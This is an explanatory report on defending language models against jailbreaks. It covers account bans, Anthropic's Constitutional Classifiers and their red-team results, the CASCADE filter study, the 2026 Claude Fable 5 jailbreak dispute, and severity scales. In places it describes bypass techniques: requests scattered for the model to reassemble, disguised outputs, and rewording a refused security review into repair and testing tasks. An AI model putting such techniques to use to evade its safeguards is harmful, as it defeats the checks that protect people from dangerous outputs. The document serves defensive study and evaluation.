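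Account bans can turn a small error rate per request into a much larger one per customer. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks one harmless request in 2,000 and the provider bans an account after three blocks. A customer who sends 2,000 harmless requests has about an 8% chance of a ban, if the errors are independent. The chance is probably higher for a chemist, because false alarms cluster around certain subjects. A provider can respond more gradually, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* notes that some accounts with repeated violations may get stricter filters instead of a ban.

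Monitoring across many queries can reveal a search that looks harmless one message at a time, but the provider has to keep or process a large amount of private conversation. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 is meant to help it study and stop jailbreaks, but the company admitted that the rule hurt its relationship with customers somewhat. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September the company introduced a system for businesses that combines automated monitoring with no data retention. Without stored conversations, investigators would presumably find it harder to check whether a newly discovered attack had been used before.

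There is little published evidence on how many attackers are stopped by bans and monitoring. UK AISI's search did not test either, because it used accounts that were exempt from both.

### What is left once the weights are public

Releasing a model's weights removes every safeguard that runs on the developer's servers, including feedback limits, bans and identity checks. Publishing the developer's classifiers with the weights would not stop an attacker, because the attacker would not run them.

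Safety training and any fixed limits the model has learned stay in the weights until someone fine-tunes the model or disables its refusals. Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining should give longer-lasting protection, because an attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge. A business that offers an open model to its customers can add its own classifiers and bans, but these protect only that business's product.

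### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented safeguards against search. They start from written rules that describe which content to allow and which to block. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic also calls these rules a constitution, but they are separate from the specification for Claude's behaviour.

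Claude uses the rules to write many example requests and answers of both kinds. The developers translate some of these examples and rewrite others in the style of known jailbreaks, then train the classifiers on the results. They also include harmless requests from a contractor to reduce wrong refusals. When a new kind of attack appears, they can revise the rules and generate new training data.

#### The 2025 version

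*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, reports a test of the first version of its classifiers on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The attempts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. They also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, though that increase could be due to chance. The jailbreak attempts were prepared in advance, so the 4.4% figure does not estimate the success rate of an attacker who revises each message.

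People who could adapt their attacks had already tested an earlier prototype. Over two months, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for one jailbreak that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

A week-long public challenge then tested the improved version with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that was borderline universal. The usual figure of 3,700 hours covers only the 339 participants who got past at least one question. All 13,960 users together spent more than 10,000 hours.

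Two features of the challenge helped the attackers. They learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have repaired them.

#### The 2026 version

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the original design, which judged inputs and outputs separately. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through harmless text for the model to reassemble, or get the model to disguise its answer. Such tricks also make the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%.

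The new version judges the reply together with the request, as the model writes it. The first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity:

P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b).

Here a is a list of numbers that represents the model's activity at one point in the text, the weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ converts the result to a probability. The model has already computed a, so the probe adds almost no computation. The system averages scores across neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't block a harmless reply.

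If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too. The final score combines the two scores before their conversion to probabilities:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

The combination works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier.

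In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four designs. They paid people to look for a single attack that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of details. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five harmful answers.

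| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Extra computing, relative to the older design | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final design, probe and then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

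The clearest improvement is in the amount of computing required. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. Its 0.05% refusal rate is about a third lower than that of the older design in the table, though both intermediate designs refused less. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop, which is relative to the 0.38% rate reported in 2025.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker, because testers found only one vulnerability in the final system. At the older design's rate, they would have expected 3.7 in 198,000 queries, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

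Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in over 1,700 hours. Participants in the paid programme also found none for the two-classifier design, but outside experts found one with considerable effort and automated tools. A threat model that includes such experts therefore needs a separate test.

### Combining safeguards: CASCADE

Most businesses can't inspect the internal activity of a model they rent, but they can put safeguards around it. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* tested 15 such defences against 19 attacks. Some defences screen the request, some add to or rewrite it, and others screen the reply. The study recommends three combinations for different priorities.

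| Priority | Combination | Average fall in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Two request filters, a safety reminder in the prompt and three reply filters | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 seconds |
| Answer quality | Two request filters and two reply filters | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 seconds |
| Low memory use | Two small request filters | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |

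The fall in attack success is relative, so a 97.4% fall would leave an attack that had worked on 80% of requests working on about 2%. The researchers measured these falls on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and then got similar results on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where the falls were 84.8% to 100%.

Adding filters brings diminishing returns. LlamaGuard and WildGuard, each used alone to filter replies, cut attack success by 67.0% and 70.8%. If they missed attacks independently, together they would cut it by about 90%, but they cut it by 83.7%, so they tend to miss the same attacks. Adding a third filter raised the reduction to 86.7% at most.

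The two larger combinations wrongly refused between 7% and 8% of 250 harmless prompts on the newer models, while the low-memory one refused 1.2%. These prompts were designed to resemble harmful ones, so these rates can't be compared with the 0.05% rate for Anthropic's classifiers on ordinary traffic. A library whose readers rarely ask alarming questions would see fewer wrong refusals, and a poison-control centre might see more.

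All the attacks were black-box and used a single message, and the researchers chose them because they worked against undefended models. An attacker who designs messages to beat these filters could do much better, as Nasr and colleagues showed with other published defences. The study also left out the most advanced commercial models, partly because the attacks almost never worked on them in trial runs. A business with a weaker model can sensibly start with the study's combinations, but it still has to test them against attackers who adapt.

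### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026 a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict a commercial AI model that the public was already using. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, in large part because they had different ideas of what the attacker could gain.

#### What happened

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5 to a small group of security partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that Amazon researchers had got restricted information about cyberattacks from Fable 5, according to media reports collected in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

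Accounts of the next day conflict. The White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the company never refused to fix the problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In this account, the government gave no details in the first call and only asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

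That evening the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States and on the company's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order contained no specific details of the security concern. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, citing a copy of the letter, reported that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

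Some export-control experts doubted that the law covered remote access to a model. S&P Global (2026) reported that a Commerce official later told Congress the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

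#### Ordinary security work or a dangerous bypass?

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who has advised the US government on export controls, read the research report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when the researchers asked. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

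Moussouris argues that this is everyday defensive work. Programmers need to find flaws, fix them and check the fixes, so a model that can't help with this is less useful to them. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls.

Anthropic's own tests support part of her argument. Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

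Officials saw a larger danger and told FOX Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyberattack abilities. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that they reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too. Nolan cites a report that the government suspected a China-linked group of using the jailbreak, though the evidence was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

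No public evidence shows that the technique gave access to Mythos 5's full abilities. But an experiment with known and planted flaws is a poor test of whether it could, because it shows that the model will answer but not whether the technique would make it find flaws that other models miss. A better test would be to try the technique on flaws that other models miss and compare the results with those from Mythos 5. Anthropic says its review found no abilities unique to its strongest models, but outsiders can't check this without the full report.

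#### How the threat model changes the verdict

The same finding can count as a success or a failure, depending on the attacker's goal.

| Attacker's goal | What the public evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Get any answer that the safeguards should block | Success: Fable 5 refused one request but did much of the same work after a change of wording |
| Find or exploit flaws that other available models can't | Not shown: weaker models produced the same results |
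| Find a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks | Not shown: the reported tasks were all closely related |

Under Anthropic's July list, the exploit code makes this a jailbreak in the strict sense, though one that gave an attacker little they couldn't get elsewhere. The list classes writing exploits as a high-risk use that Fable 5 should block. It classes repairing known flaws as benign, and finding flaws that other tools can find as low risk. Fable 5's classifiers still block many of these less risky requests as a "safety margin", so that fewer harmful ones get through.

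A foreign intelligence service has skilled staff and access to other models, so it would gain little from the results in the report. It would gain a great deal if the technique also worked on flaws that only Mythos 5 could find, so the government had reason to investigate that possibility. Treating any bypass as grounds for withdrawal is harder to defend, since Anthropic believes that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks.

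Other tests suggest that Fable 5 was harder to jailbreak than most models, though not immune. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (2026), Hall counted 11 known jailbreaks that worked on it at launch, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000, and that costs differed more than a hundredfold across four leading models. However, CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) notes that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

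Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which is close to what Moussouris had predicted. In July, Moussouris argued that the restrictions were still slowing defenders down.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic responded to the dispute by drafting a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

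- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise it, for instance if the jailbreak has no quick fix or has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

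Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it before anyone else knew would have been severe, but one that reveals it today adds nothing, because every scanner can detect it. By the same logic, the Amazon finding would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. The choice of comparison can decide the rating regardless of the other three criteria.

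Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises two objections to the draft scale. The first is that it ignores where the model is running, although a jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers. The second is that AI companies are drafting the scale that would rate their own products. The article suggests giving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a software-security organisation with its own scoring project, in which the article's author is involved.

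CNAS, a US think tank, proposes that government agencies assess jailbreaks by universality, depth, the danger of what they unlock, and how many people can obtain them. Depth means whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a long conversation or an extended task by an agent. Anthropic's draft has no separate criterion for depth, though it could matter a lot for cyberattacks that take many steps.

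Neither proposal suits the library very well. No other model can supply the neighbour's loan records, so comparing the assistant with other tools would not show how serious a leak is. The library needs to ask whose records the attacker could get, how many, and whether anyone would notice.

### A checklist for judging a reported jailbreak

1. Find the rule that forbids the output. If no rule does, the report may describe a gap in the rules or a harmless answer.
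2. Confirm which model answered and which safeguards were on. After a separate claim about Fable 5 in June, SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's finding that some of the published outputs had not come from Fable 5 at all.
3. Write down the attacker's access, knowledge, accounts and budget, including failed tries and any practice on other models.
4. Repeat the attack several times, and send the plain request equally often for comparison.
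5. Have someone who knows the subject check whether the answer is correct and useful for the forbidden goal.
6. Try to get the same answer from weaker models, search engines and ordinary tools.
7. Test the attack on forbidden requests that played no part in its development, including harder ones.
8. Estimate who else could obtain or rediscover the technique, and whether the provider would notice them using it.
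9. Before adopting a repair, measure how many legitimate requests it blocks and let an attacker adapt to it.
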